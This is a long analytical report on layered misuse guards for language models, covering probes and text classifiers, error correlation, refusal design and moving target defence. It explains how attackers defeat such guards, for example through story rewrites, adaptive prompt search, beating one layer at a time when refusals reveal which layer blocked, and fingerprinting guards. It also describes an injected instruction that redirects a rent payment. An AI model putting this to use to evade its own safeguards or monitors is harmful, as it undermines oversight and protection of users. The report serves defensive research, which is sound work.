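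Some evidence casts doubt on whether probes and text guards are complementary. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined both kinds of guard on texts that may break regulations. It concludes that activation scores respond to generally risky language rather than to how a rule applies in context, and it cites another study that reached the same conclusion about safety. If text guards rely on the same cue, a request in calm, ordinary language could get past both, even though one reads activations and the other reads text.

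### When the attack changes

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal state. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) also argue that an outside attacker cannot see the activations. Their probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5 on one safety benchmark, slightly above the 81.9 of WildGuard, a text guard more than 500 times its size. But they tested the probe on fixed prompts and excluded the deliberately disguised prompts from their jailbreak collection.

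Attackers can change a model's activations without seeing them, by changing the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed's long search over prompts got past their middle probe every time, though that probe was much simpler than Anthropic's and read only one layer of a small model. Google's probe was more sophisticated, but it still missed 42.5% of attacks after Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each one as a story. The rewriting did not use the probe's verdicts, and a more elaborate version that used feedback did no better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

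Anthropic's bounty programme is the strongest evidence that a stack with a probe can withstand attackers who adapt. But the programme tested the whole stack, including a capable text classifier and the protected model's own refusals. To measure what the probe adds, Anthropic would have to test the same model with and without the probe against similar attackers.

### When the protected model changes

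A probe depends on the protected model's internal state, so its score for a given text can change when the developer updates that model, while a text classifier's score stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes again. The study measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

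Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save money, caused large drops in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, caused them in 43% to 54%. For probes that detect harmful requests, large drops occurred in 36% of all cases, counting both lower precision and fine-tuning. Since lower precision caused very few of these drops, they must have occurred in at least half of the fine-tuning cases.

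Most of the information was still there, but the model now represented it differently. Duan could usually restore a probe by retraining it. Another method needs no new labelled examples and instead aligns the new activations with the old ones. In a separate test, it repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

Probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that look unsafe were the most stable, with large drops in 8% of cases. This stability may depend on the model and the training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same benchmark with another small model, and standard probes lost 8 to 10 points out of 100 after the model was further trained to refuse.

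An outdated probe is especially risky in a cascade like Anthropic's. The text classifier still works after a model update, but it receives only what the probe escalates, so attacks the probe no longer detects never reach the classifier. Developers can avoid this by retraining and rechecking the probe with every update. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5's own activations for the production system, but the published evidence that the two layers make different errors comes from the Sonnet 4 probe.

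### Later Anthropic models

Anthropic seems to have kept the design and extended it to other kinds of misuse. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that users may now search source code for vulnerabilities. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes these safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. This second-hand account does not mention a combined score, so the probe may now decide only which conversations the classifier reads.

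Automated attacks have also improved since the bounty tests of the probe system. In an October 2026 update to its safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated attacker and compared it with human bounty hunters on three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. On eight questions for each generation, the automated attacker beat the best human entry 23 times out of 24 and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Low discovery rates from human attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how a stack would fare against a well-equipped attacker.

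Some failures affect both guards, however different their errors are. During the first generation's bounty tests, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. In a larger lapse that came to light in 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

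## Guards as capable as the model they protect

Anthropic built its text classifier on a smaller model than the Sonnet and Opus models it protects. This is usual, because a guard that processes a lot of traffic has to use little compute. But one common piece of advice is that a guard should be about as capable as the protected model, because otherwise an attacker can phrase a request in a way that the model can interpret and the guard can't.

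Another piece of advice is to make the guard unlike the model it protects, since similar models may overlook the same requests. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that overlap between a guard and the system it monitors can make the two fail together. If capable models tend to resemble each other, it will be hard to find a guard that is both as capable as the protected model and unlike it.

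### A theorem about faster filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a mathematical version of the case for capable guards. Their setting has three parts:

- a language model that nobody trusts, and that produces harmful outputs for some prompts
- a source of innocent prompts, which is varied enough to produce a great many of them
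- a filter that passes or rejects each prompt, and that must pass nearly all the innocent ones

The filter's designers can query the model while building the filter, but the filter cannot access the model's weights or internal state when it runs.

The theorem is that for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. A fast filter must therefore let the harmful prompts through or reject the innocent ones too. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

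Ball and colleagues claim that there is at least one model that fast filters can't protect, not that this is true of every model. They accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, and they don't show that ordinary training produces such a model or how often a practical guard would miss harmful prompts. "Significantly faster" refers to running time, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out whether a guard a third of the model's size is large enough.

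Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. The warning is reasonable, but the Ethereum flaw was in software people were using, and nobody has shown that a deployed language model has the property in the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a guard as strong as the model would be safe. Ball and colleagues prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no prompt filter with realistic computing power can work, even one much stronger than the model. They prove a similar result for filters that read the model's outputs, but only for outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is easy to build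 when harm is easy to recognise. Clear instructions for making a nerve agent are probably closer to that case.

They also ask who would align a guard that is as powerful as the model, and why anyone would still use the untrusted model if such a guard existed. The objection is strong when the worry is that the model is working against its developer. It is weaker for ordinary misuse, where the developer broadly trusts the model and only needs a guard to catch some of the misuse that the model fails to refuse.

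### Guard size and accuracy

*ReasoningShield* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison of sizes. It gave the same training to several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to make guards that check a model's written reasoning. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect guard. A guard with 3 billion parameters scored 0.873 and one with 72 billion scored 0.901. Size made more difference on an intermediate class of risk, where accuracy rose from 65.4% at half a billion parameters to 76.8% at 3 billion and 83.7% at 32 billion.

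Larger guards may reduce false refusals more than misses. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that tests its own guards, compares one with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion. The larger guard scored only about one point higher on F1, out of 100, but it flagged fewer than half as many prompts in PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

Between guards from different developers, or different versions from one developer, size is a poor guide:

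- *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the smaller version did better in two families. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.
- *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small guard that came within 1.4 F1 points of the best one tested. The guards that beat it were 23 to 90 times larger, but the largest of all, a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, did much worse than several smaller ones.
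- On French prompts in the *Exstill* tests, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored 87.9 and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 56.6.

These scores are averages over fixed benchmarks, and some may be inflated because the guards were already familiar with the test prompts. In the 2025 comparison of guards, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy but did 57 percentage points worse on 145 new prompts than on public ones. A 5-billion-parameter guard from IBM's Granite family did only 6 points worse.

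The averages also provide little evidence about the main risk that capable guards are meant to reduce, which is that the model can understand a harmful request when the guard can't. *TRACE* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because some of its attacks encode the harmful request. Two of the strongest guards, both with 8 billion parameters, had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% when judging the final answers to these attacks. One of them, PolyGuard, had missed less than 10% of unsafe prompts overall. Poor understanding of the encoded text is a plausible explanation, but nobody varied only the guard's size to check whether a more capable one would have done better.

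### Whether better models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. The measure they use, called CAPA, corrects for agreement that arises only because both models are often right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

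Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and the maximum is 1.

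Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.4%, so they would agree on 64.4%. If they are actually both right on 70% and choose the same wrong option on 6%, they agree on 76%, and κ is (0.76 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.33.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of it.

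They also tested language-model judges, which marked other models' answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about using a guard to check the outputs of a closely related model.

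*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen wrong options at random. For 71 models on questions with four options, wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% at random.

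The researchers then used a regression to separate the effects of shared origins and accuracy:

| Change | Effect on matching, 349 models | Effect on matching, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models come from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Both models share a base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

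The last row adds up the regression's separate accuracy terms. In the smaller group, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as coming from the same company. Models from different companies can also be connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

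Both papers find convergence across vendors, but some of it could come from mistakes in the benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error, and this will happen more often as models improve.

The measure in *Correlated Errors* doesn't help compare guards, because a guard's verdict on a harmful request can be wrong in only one way. Any two guards that both miss a request count as matching, so every pair would score 100%. CAPA does apply to guards, and is the same as the miss correlation φ when they give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal miss rates. But Goel and colleagues used it on exam questions, with no attacker, so their result gives reason to expect capable guards to share misses but doesn't measure how many they share.

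### Requests that the model answers and guards miss

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the protected model. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent, and sampled eight replies to each version. Gemma gave at least one answer to 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version, and for 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

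Karne tested four text guards that read only the prompt, none of them from Google, and three guards that read Gemma's internal state. Each guard's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. It includes φ, the correlation between a guard's misses and Gemma's own, calculated here from the published catch rates.

| Guard | Caught when Gemma refused | Caught when Gemma answered | φ |
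|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B (text) | 63% | 55% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (text) | 55% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (text) | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard (internal state) | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe (internal state) | 67% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe (internal state) | 71% | 22% | 0.49 |

Every guard did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the only ones where catching the request prevents harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the only text guard with more parameters than Gemma, did best. It missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened, while Llama Guard missed 321.

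That result favours a capable guard from another developer, but these guards differ in size, developer and method, and OpenAI's also reasons about a written policy. The advantage of OpenAI's guard also depended on the wording. On the direct versions, its φ with Gemma rose to about 0.28, while WildGuard's stayed at about 0.15. It caught only 76% of the blunt versions, which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard almost never missed.

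Karne traces much of the overlap to a shared tendency to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. As the wording became softer, an internal measure of the request's harmfulness fell in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard. Karne then added the average difference between indirect and blunt requests to Qwen3Guard's internal state, and the share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. This is unusually good evidence about cause because the prompts themselves had not changed.

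Fifteen of the 21 pairs of guards also missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. With the combined false alarm rate held to 1%, no pair under a veto rule did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The attacks were fixed rewordings that nobody had refined against the guards, so an adaptive attacker could probably do at least as well.

### Same family or different families

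If shared ancestry were the main cause of shared misses, a developer could avoid much of the problem by choosing a guard from another family. The evidence from judges is mixed:

- *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from one family and 0.34 between families.
- Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern for open models on one dataset, where judges from the same family were slightly less correlated. On another, same-family judges were more correlated by 0.19.
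- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones.

For the strongest commercial judges, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In their test on safety data, which is closer to a guard's job, the average correlation was 0.60 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and 0.32 among the three Gemini models.

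Two studies tested whether judges favour related models. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, a Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average score of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from OpenAI and Anthropic judges. However, the Gemini judge flagged far fewer failures overall, so some of the gap may reflect general leniency. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on harmful replies from AI counsellors and found no sign that either favoured its own model family, although the two agreed on at most about 60% of replies.

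*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran its attack with guards from three model families in the loop and found that the attack kept about the same advantage whether or not the guard came from the protected model's family. A guard from a different family may still be worth choosing when the candidates are equally good, but none of this evidence supports accepting a much worse guard just because it comes from a different family.

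### What each way out costs

A developer who wants a guard that is both capable and different from the protected model could use a strong one from another developer. A guard with as many parameters as the protected model needs roughly as much computation for each token it reads, so checking the whole exchange would about double the cost of running the model. Delay can be a bigger problem than cost. The 72-billion-parameter ReasoningShield took about 30 seconds per sample, which its developers consider far too slow for live use.

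If a developer uses another company's guard and it runs on that company's computers, the developer has to send users' conversations to that company, perhaps a competitor. If the guard runs on the developer's own computers, its owner has to hand over the weights. A guard with public weights avoids both problems, but attackers can download it too and practise against it in private.

An option that takes less compute is a smaller guard that reads more of the exchange, such as the classifier in Anthropic's system that reads the prompt and answer together. This can help because a request may be disguised while the answer is plain. Karne's text guards did not read Gemma's answers, so they could not benefit from this. The graders who found those answers harmful did read them, but they also had the original request, which a guard in use would not have.

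Small guards are relatively weak at checking answers. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) found that its compact guards were competitive with larger ones on prompts but further behind on answers and on languages other than English. Reading more text also takes more computation, and checking an answer while the model writes it adds a delay at each check. In the *Exstill* measurements, each verdict took 26.8 milliseconds with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39.0 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Over ten checks, the larger guard would add about 0.12 seconds more than the smaller one. The conversation can stay on the developer's own computers, but if the guard needs earlier conversations for context, the developer would have to keep more of its users' data.

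A smaller guard may also be useful because, being less capable, it makes different errors from a stronger one. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the strongest commercial judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. On the safety data, adding five open models to six commercial ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%. On a general dataset, however, three commercial judges alone reached 93.3% and the mixed group of eleven only 91.5%, so the difference in the weaker judges' errors did not always make up for their greater number.

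An activation probe adds the least computation and delay, and it uses the model's own internal representation of the request, however capable the model becomes. The filtering theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. But running a probe requires that access, so an outside company could supply one for a closed model only if the developer shared the model's activations or weights.

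A probe relies on the model's internal state, so when the model misinterprets a request, the probe may miss it too. In Karne's test, the guards that read Gemma's internal state were the ones whose misses had the highest correlation (φ) with Gemma's own, and they missed 259 to 270 of the 344 softened requests. Karne's probes learned from only 3,000 prompts, so better training might reduce the overlap in misses.

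Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier make different errors is consistent with the φ values in the table. Anthropic compared two guards with each other, while the φ values compare each guard with the protected model's refusals. A probe can catch requests that a text classifier misses and still be a poor backup for the model. To measure how well a probe backs up the model, a developer would have to sample the model's replies to each test request and count the probe's catches only where the model answers.

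## Refusals that do not say which layer blocked

A uniform refusal changes only what an attacker learns from a block, whereas the earlier design choices all change what the guards catch. It does not affect φ or the joint bypass rate on a fixed test set, because nobody reads the refusals there. It can help only by making an adaptive attacker search for longer.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to give every refusal the same format and response time, so that nobody can tell which component blocked the request. The advice followed tests that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In those tests, layers that an attacker could defeat one at a time gave far less protection than conventional attacks had suggested. The paper also advises keeping the models used as production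 filters strictly separate from publicly available ones. Uniform refusals are of little use without this separation, because an attacker with a copy of a filter can see its verdicts anyway.

### Visible and hidden progress

Suppose a stack has three layers and each misses one attempt in 100. If the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt, they can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever worked. Each layer takes about 100 attempts, so the whole stack takes about 300. If the attacker can see only whether the request got through the stack, they need a single attempt that beats all three layers. When attempts and misses are independent, that takes about 100³, or a million, attempts. In general, if each layer takes k attempts, getting past n layers takes about n·k attempts when the attacker can see which layer blocked them and about kⁿ when they can't.

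The real difference is likely to be much smaller, partly because layers tend to miss the same requests. Suppose each layer still misses 1% of attempts overall, but an attempt that gets past the earlier layers has a 10% chance of getting past the next one. The correlation between the first two layers' misses (φ) is then only about 0.09.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed if progress is visible | 300 | 120 |
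| Attempts needed if progress is hidden | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success in 1,000 attempts if progress is hidden | 0.1% | 10% |

With this weak correlation, hiding which layer blocked a request multiplies the attacker's work by about 80 instead of more than 3,000. Uniform refusals therefore help most when the guards already fail on different requests, and they cannot substitute for such guards.

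Attempts aren't independent either, because an attacker starts with methods that have worked elsewhere and builds on the ones that seem promising. Even when a refusal doesn't say which layer blocked the request, it shows that at least one did, and an answer shows that every layer let the request through. The guards may not stay secret, since Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, identified the guards in test systems from the systems' behaviour alone. A developer can make such knowledge out of date by changing the guards, but not by making refusal messages uniform.

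The figures for visible progress are also too simple. A change that gets a request past one layer may undo what got it past another, so even an attacker who can see which layer blocked each request may need more than 300 attempts.

### What has to match

Giving every refusal the same text is not enough. At least four things have to match:

- The wording. A guard usually returns a fixed message, while the protected model refuses in its own words. To make them the same, the system has to recognise the model's refusals and replace them. It will sometimes get this wrong, for example when the model declines part of a request and helps with the rest.
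- The response codes and everything else that comes with the message, such as a stated reason, a count of the tokens written, or a charge on the bill.
- The delay. An input guard can refuse before the protected model has run, so its refusals normally arrive sooner. The system would have to hold them back.
- The point where the response stops. Many systems show an answer while the model is still writing it. If an output guard cuts the answer off halfway, the user knows that the input guard let the prompt through.

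Hiding the last of these would probably burden users the most, because the system would have to withhold every answer until the final check had finished. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write, people with harmless requests would wait 20 seconds for the first word. Making all refusals take equally long would delay only users whose requests are refused, though these may include many harmless users.

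### What three providers disclose

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all disclose much more than a uniform refusal would. The table summarises what developers can learn through each company's API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

| | Anthropic Claude | Microsoft Azure | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
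| Where the block happened | Before any output, or partway through | Separate results for the prompt and the response | Separate fields for the prompt and the response |
| Reason | Policy area, such as cyber or biology, usually with a short explanation | Type of harm, and whether a filter detected a jailbreak attempt | Reason code, and type of harm for responses |
| Strength of the verdict | No score listed | Four levels of severity | Scores from 0 to 1 for probability and severity |

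Anthropic's interface also separates blocks by guards from refusals by the protected model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block carries a "refusal" code, a prompt that fails validation produces an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) instead describes the model's refusals as carrying the same code as a block, but with a category field that shows developers which classifier was responsible. None of the documented fields shows whether the block came from the activation probe or the text classifier behind it.

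Microsoft can also return an error that describes the rule a request triggered. Developers can turn on its annotations even for filters they have set not to block, and Microsoft's newer documentation still describes annotations as available.

Google's numerical scores could help an attacker more than the layer's name would, because they can show whether a new attempt came closer to passing. But the configurable filters that produce these scores are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and they return no scores when off. The filters also cover broad types of harm, such as harassment and dangerous content. Google sometimes gives no specific reason for blocking a prompt.

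The developer who builds a product on the model receives all this information and can show the product's users the same message for every block. This hides the reason from attackers who use the product, but not from attackers who sign up as developers.

Anthropic has tried to make attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive, instead of limiting what attackers learn from them. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told developers that requests blocked before any output were free. Anthropic now charges for these requests in three categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts. It chose categories where it measures few mistaken blocks. Cyber requests blocked before any output are still free.

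If each attempt is charged for, an attacker's total charge grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, so it will hardly deter someone who needs 300 but could deter someone who needs a million. Charging and hiding the attacker's progress would therefore work better together than separately. Harmless users also have to pay for mistaken blocks in the three categories.

### What users and developers lose

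Currently, when Anthropic's guards block a request to Fable 5, its apps normally pass the request to a less capable Opus model and display a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can edit the message and try again, or report a mistaken block. If the Opus model's safeguards also block legitimate defensive security work, the user can apply to a verification programme.

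The guards also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Someone who got only a uniform refusal would not know whether to reword the question, remove a file or apply for access. They might not know that a guard had wrongly blocked the request, because the refusal could have come from the protected model itself.

Switching blocked requests to another model would be hard to combine with a uniform refusal. Currently, Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity, so the model's name is a clue to why the request was blocked. A developer could hide the name, but then users would not know that a less capable model had answered them. Removing the switch would leave more harmless requests unanswered.

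Developers need to know why requests are blocked so they can find faults in their own products. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described research jobs on Azure that sometimes stopped with only "content filter" as the reason. The developer believed the searched files contained nothing objectionable and asked how to find out what had triggered the filter. Uniform refusals would make this problem routine and give developers even less information, because they would not know that a filter was involved.

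If refusals did not say which layer blocked a request, outside auditors could still measure the joint bypass rate by attacking the whole stack, but they could not easily tell whether one good layer was stopping all the blocked attacks. If one was, an update that damaged that layer could make the stack much weaker.

### Attribution in private logs

The operator of a stack can hide the responsible layer from users and still record it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show why the record matters. They measured how many of a guarded system's refusals came from the guard and how many from the protected model. When their guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never runs. The two kinds of refusal therefore cannot overlap, and the guard's share is:

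guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a text classifier, in front of two open models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. They counted the guard's blocks by searching the stored responses for its exact message, then used a language-model judge to find the model's refusals among the rest.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
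|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setup in the last row could not occur in real use, since a guard would not receive the plain version of a request that the attacker had disguised. Zhang and colleagues included it because some evaluations give the guard the plain version, which makes the guard look far better than it is.

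When refusals don't show which layer blocked a request, a high refusal count can hide a guard that blocked nothing. In a test with requests in images, one system refused 100 of 100 requests, and its guard, which could read images, produced 99 of those refusals. Another system refused 91, but its guard could read only text and produced none of them.

Zhang and colleagues could easily separate the refusals because they ran the guard and knew its exact message. They point out that an outside attacker doesn't know that message. Outside auditors would have the same difficulty. If every layer returned the same refusal, even the operator couldn't use this method on logs that contained only what users received. The system would have to record which layer blocked the request, along with the model's original reply, before replacing the message.

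The guard's share also does not measure the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests if it had received them. If the stack stops at the first block, later layers never receive the blocked request, so an operator cannot calculate the miss correlation φ from ordinary logs. To estimate it, the operator would have to run a sample of blocked requests through the remaining layers without sending the results to anyone. This takes extra computation and requires storing some users' most sensitive conversations.

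Private logs can also make appeals possible. A uniform refusal could include a random reference number that reveals nothing about the layer, and support staff could use it to look up the record. Anthropic already asks customers to quote a request ID if it keeps declining one kind of request after they reword it. Attackers could appeal too, so staff would need to limit what they disclose. Even so, a person answering appeals gives away information much more slowly than an interface that answers thousands of automated queries. Approved auditors could read the same logs, though they would have to trust that the operator's records were complete.

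### Explanations that help the user more than the attacker

Developers may be able to explain a refusal partially. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for AI agents to write explanations that help a legitimate user but not an attacker. The guard checks each action before the agent takes it. If it rejects the action, both the agent and the attacker can read its message.

In one of FORK's examples, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guard rejects the change. If the guard returns only a fixed message, the agent gives up and the rent payment stays wrong. If the guard explains that a new account must appear in at least two records, the attacker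 can forge another record. FORK's guard instead restates the previous payment and explains that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of any condition that a forged record could meet.

FORK leaves the models' weights unchanged and builds up written instructions for the guard on what to reject and what to disclose. Man and colleagues developed these over four rounds of training for the guard and four for an attacker. Each training case paired a harmless goal with a harmful one in the same setting. The attacker had five successive attempts and could read every message from the guard. Both sides then revised their instructions based on what had worked. Each side also faced earlier versions of the other, so that a fix for the latest attack would not reopen an old weakness.

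On a set of new scenarios with an adaptive attacker, the average attack success rate across three agents was 78.4% without a guard, 55.0% with the best competing guard, and 14.1% with FORK. But FORK differs from that competing guard in both what it rejects and what its messages disclose, so these figures do not show how much the messages mattered.

Another experiment used one agent and one underlying guard model, and is closer to a test of uniform refusals:

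| Guard | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained, explains rejections | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Without training, explanations raised the attack success rate by nine percentage points and barely helped harmless tasks. With 474 scenarios, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the increase may have come from the agent itself sometimes using an explanation to complete the harmful action, rather than from attackers reading the messages. Explanations also raised the success rate on a different set of attacks that never adapted, from 1.2% to 2.7%.

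FORK almost matched the security of the fixed message and completed about ten percentage points more of the harmless tasks under attack. Some of this improvement came from better decisions about what to reject. To separate the two effects, Man and colleagues ran a stronger guard model with the learned instructions, first with a fixed message and then with the learned explanations. The explanations raised completion of harmless tasks under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attack success rate hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%. The fixed message also wasted computation, because the agent kept trying actions that the guard would reject. The guard ran 36.0 times per completed harmless task with the fixed message and 26.4 times with the explanations.

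In this setting, a fixed message had a large drawback and no measurable advantage over a carefully written explanation. But the attacker had only five attempts at each scenario, and someone with thousands might learn more from the explanations. Man and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they warn that attackers who prepare against the finished guard may find other weaknesses.

The setting also suits explanations unusually well, because the guard has a trusted copy of the real user's request and can explain a rejection by referring to it. When someone asks a chatbot directly for help with a weapon, the user may be the attacker, and the guard has no separate request to rely on. Any explanation that would help a toxicologist rephrase a legitimate question would help a poisoner in the same way.

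FORK is a single guard, so its results cannot show what happens when an attacker learns which of several layers blocked a request. Neither Man and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared the joint bypass rate of a stack with and without uniform refusals. McKenzie and colleagues didn't isolate the effect either, because their two test conditions differed in more than what the refusals revealed. The million-to-300 ratio is therefore an illustration, and the benefit for a real stack could range from negligible to very large.

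Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving similar attackers the same stack and number of attempts, and telling only half of them which layer blocked each attempt. They would need to report the attackers' success rate after different numbers of attempts, since a uniform refusal might only delay a break. They could also measure how many legitimate users recover from a mistaken block under each policy.

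## Guards chosen at random or changed over time

Uniform refusals are meant to keep attackers from learning about the guards. A developer can also accept that attackers will learn, and keep changing the guards so that what they learn goes out of date. In network security this is called moving target defence. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, define it as continuously shifting a system's configuration to remove the advantage attackers have over a static system. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) applies the argument to language models, arguing that an attacker revises the prompt after each failure while the typical defence retains nothing from past attacks.

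People often discuss the following designs together, but they work differently:

- **Random selection:** the system has several guards and picks one at random for each request.
- **Rotation:** one guard checks every request, and the developer replaces it from time to time.
- **Random alteration:** the guard stays the same, but the system makes random changes to the input before checking it.
- **Secret configuration:** nothing changes, but the developer hides something useful to an attacker, such as a guard's instructions.

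### The arithmetic of a random choice

Suppose the system picks guard i with probability qᵢ, and an attack gets past that guard with probability aᵢ. One attempt then succeeds with probability

P(success) = Σ qᵢ·aᵢ

If an attack always passes one guard and never passes another, choosing between the two with equal probability lets it through 50% of the time. Running both guards would block it every time. If the attacker tries five times and the guard is chosen independently each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

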